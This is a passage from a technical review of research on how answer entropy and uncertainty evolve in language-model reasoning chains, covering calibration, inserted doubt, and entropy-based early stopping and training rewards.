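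Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also say that reasoning-optimized models align best, but they tested only one, a seven-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. It scored 0.795 on GSM8K, behind the tuned Qwen2.5-14B, and −0.775 on MATH, the lowest score of all.

They attribute low scores on MATH to problems that exceed a model's abilities. For the distilled model, the cause may instead be the token limit. They capped generation at 600 tokens and counted any output without a readable answer as a "null" answer. Cochran found that more than half of this model's chains on MATH-500 were unfinished at that length. Suppose all sixteen continuations from an early prefix run out of tokens. The null answer then has probability 1 and entropy is zero. If four of the sixteen continuations from a later prefix reach the correct answer and the rest still run out, the correct answer's probability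 rises to 0.25 and entropy to 0.562 nats. The coefficient is then negative even though the model is getting closer to the answer.

### What the coefficient measures

The coefficient depends heavily on whether the correct answer is the one the model considers most probable. With two possible answers, entropy falls as the more probable one gains probability. If the correct answer is the more probable one throughout, entropy and the correct answer's surprisal rise and fall together, so the coefficient is strongly positive. If it is the less probable one throughout, they move in opposite directions, so the coefficient is strongly negative. Training that makes a model more accurate will therefore tend to raise the coefficient, even if certainty predicts correctness no better than before.

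The average coefficient can also be positive when the assumption fails. In the counterexample, each chain has a coefficient of +1 if it moves towards the correct answer and −1 if it moves away. If 70% of chains move towards it, the average coefficient is +0.4, but the average correct-answer gain is 0.7 × 0.588 − 0.3 × 1.609, or −0.071 nats. The signs differ because confident errors and confident successes have equal weight in the coefficient, while an error loses almost three times as many nats as a success gains.

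The coefficient has two other limitations. It is positive when entropy and surprisal rise together, as in a chain that starts out right and grows doubtful. It is also undefined for a chain whose entropy never changes, which excludes any chain that is certain of a wrong answer from start to finish.

The result depends on the content of the reasoning. When Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each prefix for 100 GSM8K questions, the coefficient for the tuned Qwen2.5-3B fell from 0.744 to −0.005, and three other models showed similar drops. Prefix length alone therefore can't explain the correlation. The coefficients of the same four models stayed clearly positive when the researchers doubled the number of samples or changed the temperature.

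### Fine-tuning a single model

Comparing a base model with its tuned version does not show which part of the tuning mattered. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues therefore used LoRA to fine-tune the base version of Gemma-2-2B on the worked solutions in GSM8K's training set, going through the data three times. They measured the coefficient on test questions after every 25 training steps. The coefficient started negative, rose steadily and stayed positive.

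This is the best evidence that supervised training can produce the correlation, because nothing else about the model changed. But the training probably also made the model more accurate on these problems and more consistent in stating a readable answer, and either change could raise the coefficient. A second run, on equally fluent solutions with wrong answers, would help show whether the effect depends on correct answers in the training data.

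The same researchers looked for two further signs of alignment. In models with high coefficients, correct chains gained a larger share of their total information about the answer early on, and entropy distinguished correct chains from incorrect ones well before the answer appeared. Both patterns were weaker or absent in models with low coefficients. However, the early separation was measured between chains from different questions, so some of it may come from easy questions on which the model was confident from the start, as with QwQ-32B in *Think or Not?*.

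### Certain and wrong

Chains can reach a wrong answer by several routes. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sort failures by what happened to the correct answer:

- Never discovered: it was never the most probable answer.
- Escape: it was the most probable at first but not at the end.
- Failed rescue: it took the lead partway through and then lost it.
- Stochastic miss: it was the most probable at the last prefix, but the chain happened to end on another answer.

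Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of these failures. Entropy can fall with any of them, and nearly a third of the monotone chains in Zhao's pilot reached wrong answers.

Reasoning models can end up as certain of a wrong answer as of a right one. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* measures answer entropy for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B on problems from US mathematics competitions, using eight answers elicited at each of several points in the reasoning chain. Entropy fell similarly along the chain at every level of difficulty, and it ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong. The researchers therefore left answer entropy out of their search for features that predict correctness.

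This seems to contradict Cochran's results for final entropy, but Cochran usually measured entropy before the chain had stated its answer. By the end of a complete chain, the model has already written its conclusion and only has to repeat it, so low entropy there is weak evidence that the conclusion is correct.

A model's own text can raise its confidence without any new argument. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-VL-8B answered 200 visual mathematics questions. The model then reasoned and answered again with its earlier work in view, and after one round of this, the probability it gave its answer was close to 1. In a separate test on questions about images, wrong answers tended to receive higher probability when the reasoning mentioned them more often.

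The effect also appears with text questions. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, compared seven models' direct answers on MMLU with their answers after reasoning. Reasoning raised the probability of the chosen option in every model, and the increase was larger when the option was wrong. This may be partly because confidence in wrong answers starts lower and has more room to rise.

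Fu and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with and without reasoning. Reasoning increased the error for five of the seven models. It rose from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B, for example, but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, the error rose for all seven. Because the answers to those questions were the same, so was the accuracy, which means reasoning had made the models more confident without making them more accurate.

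Models' own statements of confidence show a similar pattern. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, how sure they were of their answers. The models often reported more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and reasoning for longer raised that confidence. Having a model look for flaws in the finished chain improved calibration for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These results support the general pattern, but stated confidence is a different quantity from answer entropy.

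### The same mistake in every chain

Sampling several complete chains avoids the problem of a model repeating one chain's conclusion. If the chains reach different answers, the model was less certain than any one of them suggests. This works only if wrong chains reach different wrong answers.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning stage. Both modes use the same weights, so training can't explain any difference between them. Each model answered every question eight times, and Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If six answers are wrong, with four alike and the other two different from those and from each other, that probability is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4.

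Reasoning raised this probability in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the 32-billion-parameter model. It also rose in all nine combinations with enough data to compare only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. But reasoning also made errors rarer, reducing the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were correct from 36.9% to 13.6%.

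Disagreement between chains still helped identify wrong answers. Across Althoubi's eight models, the entropy of the eight chains' answers distinguished right from wrong with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.83 to 0.88. The entropy of the answer's tokens within one chain was inconsistent. For a single model, its area under the curve ranged from 0.389 to 0.803, depending on the benchmark.

Althoubi also reports that in the smaller Qwen3 model, a higher probability for the answer token predicted a correct answer when the model didn't reason and a wrong answer when it did. This finding rests on the sign of that probability's weight in a formula that combines six signals. A signal can have a negative weight in such a formula and still be higher for correct answers on its own, so this is weaker evidence than the coinciding errors.

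Sometimes a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is sampled. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for science and trivia questions where a model gave the same wrong answer in all fifteen samples and in its most probable response. They tested models with one to 72 billion parameters. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but these consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so.

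Tan and colleagues then tried to detect both types of error using semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before calculating entropy. The area under the ROC curve was 0.82–0.92 for errors that varied across samples and 0.36–0.54 for consistent errors. The low scores for consistent errors follow largely from their definition, because the samples all agree on them. The number of consistent errors is the more important finding.

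*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) provides a test without that selection. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, average semantic entropy was 0.060 nats for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. Entropy distinguished the two poorly, with an area under the curve of 0.58. Models may have learned these misconceptions from human text and become confident in them for the same reason that people do.

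A different model can sometimes expose such errors. Tan and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

### Does later training make certainty more trustworthy?

The alignment coefficient improves with instruction tuning, but calibration often gets worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the base and tuned versions of six models. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%.

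*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why pre-training should make a model's confidence match its accuracy. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right only 60% of the time. It could predict its training text better by lowering the probability of its most probable answers, so pre-training should remove the error, provided the model can predict in advance how likely it is to give each answer. Training on preferences or rewards has a different objective and does not tend to remove this error.

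One study sampled 50 answers per question and compared the share of samples that gave the most common answer with how often that answer was right. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on both mathematics and factual questions. In one family built on Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning left calibration fairly good, but further training on preferences made it much worse.

Chains of thought also worsened calibration in mathematics, because a model usually can't predict its answer before working it out. Base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the next. Tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder competition problems.

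These findings are hard to reconcile with the negative coefficients that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues report for several base models on GSM8K. If a model's favoured answer is right more often than its confidence implies, growing certainty should be a sign that the answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues included five worked examples in every prompt, which may have helped base models write usable solutions.

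A tuned model can move toward the correct answer more often than its base model and still be worse calibrated. Suppose both models start with a probability of 0.5 on each of two answers. The base model raises one answer to 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, while the tuned model raises one to 0.95 and is right 80% of the time.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Final confidence | 60% | 95% |
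| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Average alignment coefficient | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Average correct-answer gain (nats) | +0.020 | +0.053 |

The tuned model does better on accuracy, alignment and gain, but its confidence is 15 points too high. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that instruction tuning changes models in roughly this way. The tuned models considered fewer answers, committed to one earlier and were more accurate.

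Training can also aim to strengthen the link between certainty and correctness. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that samples several responses to each question and rewards the correct ones. It adds a second reward for correct responses that agree with the others and for incorrect responses that disagree with them. This second reward is meant to make agreement between samples a better sign that an answer is correct.

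## Can a rise in doubt help the reasoning?

A rise in doubt can help, because a model that has settled on a wrong answer usually has to become less certain before it finds the right one. Kim and colleagues object on this basis to accounts of reasoning as steady accumulation, which they say describe a model carrying out one task after another but leave out how it recovers from an error it has not noticed. Ton and colleagues, for instance, treat a corrected wrong turn as exploration that their theorem doesn't cover. Experiments show that inserting doubt into a failed chain of reasoning can lead the model to the right answer. The evidence that models' own doubts improve their answers is weaker.

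### Errors that no step reveals

Kim and colleagues use the term "silent divergence" for reasoning in which each step still seems to follow from the last while the correct answer becomes less probable. No contradiction appears, so nothing prompts the model to go back to earlier steps.

They sampled eight solutions to each of 600 competition problems, using Qwen models without reasoning training, and had GPT-5 examine the wrong ones. Depending on the model and benchmark, 50–83% of wrong responses had collapsed into incoherence, invented facts, repetition, a change of topic or an endless loop. This is weak evidence for silent divergence in particular, because any reader can see a loop. They also told GPT-5 that every solution it examined was wrong, and did not have it look for the same faults in correct ones.

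Kim and colleagues then distinguish two ways of recovering. In reactive correction, the model revises its work after reaching an explicit error, such as a negative length. In proactive correction, it rechecks an earlier step without a visible error. They counted the chains that took a wrong path, corrected it and reached the right answer. Each ordinary model produced at most 44 such chains out of 4,800, and most of those corrections were reactive. The four reasoning models each produced between 622 and 755, of which 22–35% were proactive, so most of their corrections were also reactive.

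Proactive doubt is also usually mistaken. In a sample of 80 responses from each reasoning model, GPT-5 classified the model as being on a wrong path in only 24.4% of cases, on average. Doubt could still be informative, depending on how often the model is on a wrong path overall. If that rate is 5%, the model is about five times as likely as usual to be on a wrong path when it expresses doubt, but if it is 24%, doubt doesn't help locate errors.

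### Losing confidence before finding the answer

One of the chains that Kim and colleagues print contains an example of useful doubt. The problem, from the 2024 AIME, is to find the squared radius of the smallest sphere that can contain every box with surface area 54 and volume 23. The model first looks for the box with the shortest diagonal, which would make the squared radius about 8.17. Then it writes, "I think I made a critical mistake here." A sphere that can hold every box must fit the one with the longest diagonal, so the correct squared radius is 657/64, or about 10.27.

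The table adds invented probabilities to this chain, with the two values as the only possible answers. In this example, the model notices its mistake in 60% of continuations from before the doubt and reaches the correct answer in 95% of those, so its final answer is correct 57% of the time.

| Point in the chain | Elicited answer correct | Its entropy (nats) | Eventual answer correct | Its entropy (nats) |
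|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the shortest diagonal | 10% | 0.325 | 57% | 0.683 |
| Notices the mistake | 50% | 0.693 | 95% | 0.199 |
| Finds the longest diagonal | 98% | 0.098 | 98% | 0.098 |

When the model notices its mistake, it loses its reason for the old answer before it has worked out the new one, so the entropy of the elicited answer more than doubles. The log-probability of the correct answer rises by 1.609 nats at this step, compared with 0.673 at the next, so the most valuable step would fail a test for steady decline. The entropy of the eventual answer falls at the same step, because the model is now likely to finish correctly.

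Merging the last two steps into one would hide the rise, and entropy would then fall from 0.325 to 0.098 nats.

### What the words of doubt contribute

Kim and colleagues suppose that a model forms an internal assessment of how reliable its chain is. They argue that this assessment has no effect until the model writes it down, because the model generates each token from the tokens before it. A phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" puts the assessment into the text, where later steps can use it. They call this epistemic verbalization and treat it as a second source of information alongside the ordinary working.

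The argument goes too far. If the assessment had no effect on what the model writes next, the model could not write the words of doubt either. In the usual language model design, later tokens can also draw on the internal states computed at earlier ones. The weaker claim that a written doubt can add usable information is more plausible, because the doubt, like any intermediate result, gives later computation something to start from. It adds no Shannon information about the answer to a mathematics problem.

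Kim and colleagues also applied the method that Qian and colleagues used to find information peaks at words such as "Wait". On the sphere problem, the score tended to rise where the model evaluated its own work, but not at a "Hmm" without an evaluation. Because this result comes from a single problem, it illustrates the theory but is only a weak test of it.

### Does doubt guarantee convergence?

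Kim and colleagues offer a proof that occasional doubt is enough. Suppose that whenever entropy is above a threshold $\eta$, the next token expresses doubt with probability at least $\rho$, and that every such token lowers entropy by at least $\delta$. If $\tau$ is the number of steps until entropy first reaches $\eta$, the paper states that

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \leq \frac{\mathbb{E}[H_0] - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

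If suitable values of $\rho$ and $\delta$ exist for every threshold, expected entropy tends to zero. The proof adds up the falls in entropy, which average at least $\rho\delta$ per step and have a limited total. But this requires that steps without doubt never raise entropy, and the proof simply assumes that no step does.

Subtracting $\eta$ in the bound is also a mistake, because the last step can take entropy below the threshold rather than exactly to it. Suppose entropy starts at 0.693 nats, the threshold is 0.6, and a doubt at every step lowers entropy by 0.3. Entropy passes the threshold after one step, but the formula gives at most 0.31 steps. The correct bound is $\mathbb{E}[H_0]/(\rho\delta)$, which is 2.31 here.

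The corrected bound still holds if entropy falls only on average, as long as the average fall is at least $\rho\delta$ at every prefix above the threshold. Entropy can then rise in individual chains, and can even go back above the threshold after reaching it. Average entropy still tends to zero if there are finitely many possible answers and expected entropy never rises from any prefix.

The eventual answer meets this last condition, but the theorem isn't needed there, because the eventual answer is fixed once a chain has ended and so has zero entropy, with or without doubt along the way. The theorem would be useful for the elicited answer, but the condition can fail in that case. If doubt lowers entropy by 0.2 nats at one step in ten and the other nine steps raise it by 0.05 nats on average, entropy grows by an average of 0.025 nats per step.

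The assumption about doubt is also hard to accept for the elicited answer, because the useful doubt in the sphere example raises that answer's entropy. Kim and colleagues support the assumption with experiments in which doubt helps failed chains recover, but those experiments measure whether the chains recover, not how entropy changes when the doubt appears.

Most importantly, the result concerns the model's certainty, which can rise even when its answer is wrong. The entropy in the proof is that of the model's own distribution, whichever answer it favours, although the paper's abstract describes "convergence toward the correct answer". Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6, then checks it twice and confirms it each time, raising the probability to 0.8 and then 0.95. Entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.500 to 0.199 nats, as the theorem requires. Proving convergence to the correct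 answer would take a further assumption linking certainty to correctness, such as the one that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues propose.

### Inserting doubt

The experiments give better support than the proof does. Kim and colleagues took incorrect reasoning chains from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on three mathematics benchmarks and cut each one 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through. The model then continued, either directly or after a short inserted phrase such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." None of the phrases identified the error. Inserting doubt recovered around 15% of the failed chains.

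Some chains would have recovered anyway, since cutting a chain gives the model another attempt. The continuations without an added phrase control for this. Their recovery rate fell almost to zero when the cut came 90% of the way through, while the rate for continuations with a phrase of doubt fell more slowly, so doubt made the most difference late in the chain.

This control doesn't show that doubt itself was responsible. On the same sphere problem, Qwen3-8B-Base repeated one algebraic identity for more than 200 steps. Almost any new sentence might break such a loop, so it would have been useful to test a neutral phrase too.

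The experiment also includes only failed chains, so doubt could not turn a right answer wrong. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) tested both right and wrong answers in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B solve MATH-500 problems at many stages of its training, then ran it again with an added instruction to reconsider. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% over 320,000 pairs of answers, and the gains were larger where the first response had high average token entropy. On cryptic crosswords, accuracy rose by only 0.45 points.

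In mathematics, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong, about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At equal rates, a model that started out right more than half the time would lose accuracy. The comparison is with the first answer, not with a second run that lacked the instruction, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the doubt.

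Reasoning models may withstand false doubt better. Zhou and colleagues chose 96 points at which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B would have answered correctly if stopped, and inserted a statement that the model had made a mistake and its answer was incorrect. The model still finished correctly 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.8% without the statement, a difference well within the margin of error. If this holds more widely, doubt can be useful even when three-quarters of it is mistaken, because false doubt uses extra tokens but barely reduces accuracy.

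### Removing doubt

Doubt is harder to remove than to add. Kim and colleagues blocked nine words associated with doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", in two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Performance dropped by around 10%. The models sometimes wrote phrases such as "hold on" instead, so the experiment removed only part of the doubt.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned a similar list of words and found almost no harm in three models trained with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +3.3 points, while the reasoning chains became 14–31% shorter. The models still checked their work, but less often.

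Training may explain the disagreement. When Wang, Feng and colleagues banned the words in smaller, distilled Qwen3 models, accuracy fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Kim and colleagues' two models were also distilled. Difficulty seems to matter too. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports minimal loss from a similar restriction on a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the test was MATH-500, which is easier. QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, lost 4.6 points when Hwang and colleagues banned words such as "Wait", which doesn't fit the training explanation.

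Kim and colleagues also used fine-tuning to remove doubt, to stop models from rephrasing it. They told each model to reason without expressing uncertainty, collected 800 of its correct solutions and trained it on them. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems.

| Model | Before | After | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 4 → 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 5 → 1 |
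| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 5 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15 → 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 24 → 13 |

All five models got worse, although every training solution was correct. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also concludes that suppressing expressions of uncertainty too strongly can substantially harm reasoning, even with correct training solutions.

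The size of the largest drop is doubtful. Before fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 50.0%, 70.0% or 80.0% depending only on the sampling settings. Kim and colleagues report each original model's score under the better of two temperatures, but in a related fine-tuning experiment they scored the models at temperature zero. If they also used temperature zero here, the fair comparison is between 50.0% before fine-tuning and 43.3% after, a loss of two problems. The training solutions probably differed in other ways too, since problems that a model can solve without hesitation tend to be easier and need shorter solutions.

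In the related experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on 800 solutions full of doubt, in which "wait" appears 77 times on average. Three models improved, by a factor of up to 2.6, while others got much worse. The improvement did not necessarily come from better self-correction. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first statement of an answer to the sixth, with the same number of training tokens each time. Training on the longest version gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on the shortest. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and changes after the first answer accounted for 0.3.

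Kang and colleagues also examined eight reasoning models and found that, once a model had stated an answer, more than 90% of its later checks confirmed it. Usually, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first answer took up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 points. But their method counts everything before the first stated answer, including any doubt that helped the model reach it, as part of the first try. In the sphere problem, the decisive doubt came before the model stated a final result.

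### Changes of mind that models make unprompted

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro looked directly at whether models benefit from changing course. They trained three small models with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o label the chains in which a model abandoned one strategy for another. Across more than a million chains, about 6% contained such a change.

| Model | Task | Chains with a change | Correct with a change | Correct without |
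|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Cryptic crosswords | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour (sliding blocks) | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.50% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.04% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

For the smallest model, the paper also reports combined results across tasks, in which 2.57% of chains with a change were correct, compared with 16.44% of those without. This exaggerates the contrast, because about 83% of the changes come from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solves. When the tasks are separated, chains with a change were correct much less often in mathematics but more often in crosswords.

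Part of the gap in mathematics exists because models change course more often on problems they tend to get wrong. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared chains for the same problem, the gap for the smallest model shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3. The advantage in crosswords shrank from 10.5 points to 3.3 and was no longer statistically significant.

Even the adjusted gap does not show that changing course does harm, because a model is more likely to change course when its chain has already gone wrong. Suppose 80% of chains stay on track, never change course and are correct 90% of the time. The other 20% go wrong, and half of those change course, which raises their chance of being correct from 5% to 20%. Chains that change course are then correct 20% of the time and all the others 81%, even though changing course helped. The same caution applies to Zhao and Cochran's finding that chains with more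 rises in entropy are less often correct.

The study is still good evidence against treating a change of course as a sign of insight. Such changes did not become reliably helpful later in training or when average token entropy was high. But the models were small, and they seldom changed course, which Kim and colleagues would expect of models with little training in expressing doubt.

### When further reasoning loses a correct answer

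Doubt could also make a model abandon a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues measure this by comparing two probabilities at the same prefix. The commitment, $\pi_k$, is the probability that the elicited answer is correct, and the verdict, $\Phi_k$, is the probability that the eventual answer will be correct. Stopping improves accuracy exactly when the commitment is higher than the verdict. If two chains both have a verdict of 50%, but commitments of 75% and 25%, stopping the first and letting the second continue is better.

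The gap between the two probabilities equals the loss still to come:

$$\pi_k - \Phi_k = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \geq k} b_j \,\Big|\, c_k\Big]$$

Here $b_j$ is the drift at step $j$, the predictable part of the change in commitment. The verdict alone cannot show whether continuing does harm, because the verdict is a martingale in both cases.

To estimate how continuing to reason after a correct answer affects accuracy, researchers elicited an answer every 512 tokens from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as it worked on MATH-500. In 379 chains, an elicited answer was correct within the first 2,048 tokens. The researchers returned to the first correct answer in each of these chains, regardless of how the chain had originally ended, and sampled four new continuations from that point. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 5.2.

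The losses were concentrated at a few points and in a few problems. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. At the 12 points whose original chains had ended with a wrong answer, 47.9% of the new continuations kept the correct one, compared with 98.0% at the other points. In a separate run of eight chains on each of 367 problems, ten problems produced 40% of the chains that had a correct answer early and a wrong one at the end.

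At 90 of these points, Zhou and colleagues also inserted a specific wrong answer, presented as the result of careful rechecking. The answer elicited from the model was then correct only 32.2% of the time. When the model continued reasoning, however, it finished correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the misleading hint. Stopping at the moment of greatest doubt would therefore have left most of the answers wrong.

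A common kind of graph, which plots accuracy at each length for the chains still running, can make these losses look larger than they are. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, that accuracy fell by 8.3 points. The chains that kept going improved by 8.5 points, but the average lost 16.8 points because the chains that had finished, which were more often correct, were no longer counted. Zhou and colleagues found improvement within chains in all eleven combinations of model and setting they tested, though in one the interval included zero. They also calculated that perfect stopping, with knowledge of the correct answers, would raise accuracy by only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 points for a seven-billion-parameter one.

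This evidence comes from mathematics and from models with at most eight billion parameters, and it is limited for very hard problems. In a small test on AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer early in only 12 of 120 chains. It kept the answer in all 12, but with so few cases, the true rate at which it loses correct early answers could be as high as about 25%.

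## Should a model be trained or stopped by how its uncertainty falls?

Falling uncertainty is a fairly good guide to when a model can stop reasoning, but rewarding it in training is risky. A stopping rule can work as long as low entropy means the answer has settled, because a model that has settled on a wrong answer usually gains little by continuing. For a reward to work, falling uncertainty must also go with correct answers, and still do so after the model has learned to earn the reward.

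### Adding up evidence before stopping

Xu and colleagues, who divide reasoning into an uncertain phase and a confident one, stop a chain once enough evidence suggests that it has entered the confident phase. They use the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a statistical method from 1954 for detecting a change in a series of readings:

1. Use 100 sample chains to estimate how often each level of entropy occurs in the uncertain phase ($f_0$) and in the confident phase ($f_1$).
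2. In a new chain, elicit an answer every 128 tokens and measure its average token entropy, $H_i$.
3. Calculate $Z_i = \log [f_1(H_i)/f_0(H_i)]$, which is positive if the reading is more typical of the confident phase.
4. Add it to a running sum that never goes below zero: $S_i = \max(0, S_{i-1} + Z_i)$.
5. Stop and give the elicited answer when the sum reaches a threshold $h$.

Suppose 90% of readings are low in the confident phase and 30% in the uncertain phase. A low reading then adds $\log(0.9/0.3)$, or 1.10, and a high reading subtracts 1.95. With a threshold of 4, one chain might go like this:

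| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | High | Low | High | Low | Low | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Running sum | 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 2.45 | 3.55 | 4.65 |

The rule stops the chain at the tenth reading. A rule that acted on the first low reading would have stopped it at the second reading. Without the reset to zero, the early high readings would have delayed the stop until at least the twelfth reading, and a long uncertain phase would delay it much longer.

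After a real change, the expected delay in detecting it is about the threshold $h$ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $f_1$ from $f_0$. Xu and colleagues chose thresholds of 35, 65 and 125 for their three models, which imply delays of 40 to 95 readings, or roughly 5,000 to 12,000 tokens. They set the thresholds high because accuracy keeps improving for a while after entropy drops. In theory, false alarms are also extremely rare at these thresholds, but the basic version of the theory assumes that readings within a phase are independent, and readings from one chain are not.

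The table compares the rule with two others. DEER stops at the first high-confidence answer, and Dynasor stops when successive answers agree. The figures are averages over three reasoning models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Complete chain | 64.3% | 13,814 |
| CUSUM | 63.06% | 12,413 |
| DEER | 59.78% | 12,558 |
| Dynasor | 58.70% | 12,608 |

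CUSUM was more accurate than both rival methods and used slightly fewer tokens, but it was 1.3 points less accurate than letting every chain finish. Xu and colleagues report a token saving of 11.1%, but their averages give about 10%.

CUSUM's advantage seems to come from chains whose entropy dips and rises again. In one analysis of AIME 2025, DEER lost 14.6 points of accuracy on such chains, Dynasor lost 8.7 and CUSUM lost 1.5. The baseline in this analysis is puzzling because it implies that the model solved about 62% of the problems, while the main results give 41% for the same model and benchmark.

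CUSUM detects whether an answer has settled, not whether it is correct. Among settled chains that would have ended correctly, it kept 95.7% of the right answers and saved 13.0% of the tokens. Among settled chains that would have ended wrongly, it saved 20.4% of the tokens but corrected none of the answers. This fits Zhou and colleagues' calculation that even perfect stopping would add only about two points of accuracy.

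The same thresholds carried over less well to programming. On the LiveCodeBench benchmark, Qwen3-4B-Thinking used about 10% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 86.6%.

Xu and colleagues also use the final sum to weight each complete chain's vote. With 64 chains per problem, this raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy on AIME 2025 by 3.33 points over an unweighted vote. Weighting, unlike stopping, helps only if the more certain chains are more often correct. The sum also keeps growing while a chain rechecks an answer it has settled on, so a longer chain can get more weight without being more certain.

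### Stopping at one low reading

A simpler rule in *Think or Not?*, called Adaptive Think, stops as soon as one reading is low enough. For $l$ possible answers, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{l}\Big(-\sum_a p_k(a) \log_2 p_k(a)\Big) \leq \frac{\alpha}{e \ln 2}$$

The left side is answer entropy in bits, divided by the number of answers. On the right, $1/(e \ln 2)$, about 0.531, is the most any one answer can contribute to entropy. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strict the rule is.

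Dividing by the number of answers makes the rule looser when there are more answers. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a model choosing between two answers must give one of them a probability of about 98.6% before it stops. With ten answers, 93.8% is enough if the other nine are equally likely.

Adaptive Think saved far more tokens than CUSUM did. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B's average token count fell from 14,596 to 4,634, while accuracy went from 70.67% to 71.33%. That is one more correct answer out of 150 (five runs on 30 problems), so accuracy was essentially unchanged. On GSM8K, tokens fell by 66% and accuracy rose from 97.00% to 97.73%.

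The rule is sensitive to its threshold. Compared with $\alpha = 0.1$, the loosest setting tested lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy by 28 points on ProntoQA, to 71.60%, and by 17 points on MMLU-Pro, to 60.00%. The change affected CommonsenseQA much less, so the best setting depends on the task. Xu and colleagues instead used separate problems to choose one threshold for each model, then kept it for every benchmark.

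It is unclear why a single reading worked so well for QwQ-32B when DEER, which also acts on a single reading, lost accuracy in the other comparison. The models in that comparison were smaller, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and DEER measures confidence differently. Xu and colleagues did not test Adaptive Think.

### Rewarding drops in token entropy

Most of the training methods build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers each question several times. Training makes a chain of reasoning more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If only correctness is rewarded, all correct chains in a group count equally, but an extra reward can favour some of them.

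Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, noticed that token entropy dropped more often and more sharply in correct chains than in incorrect ones. Their method rewards those drops:

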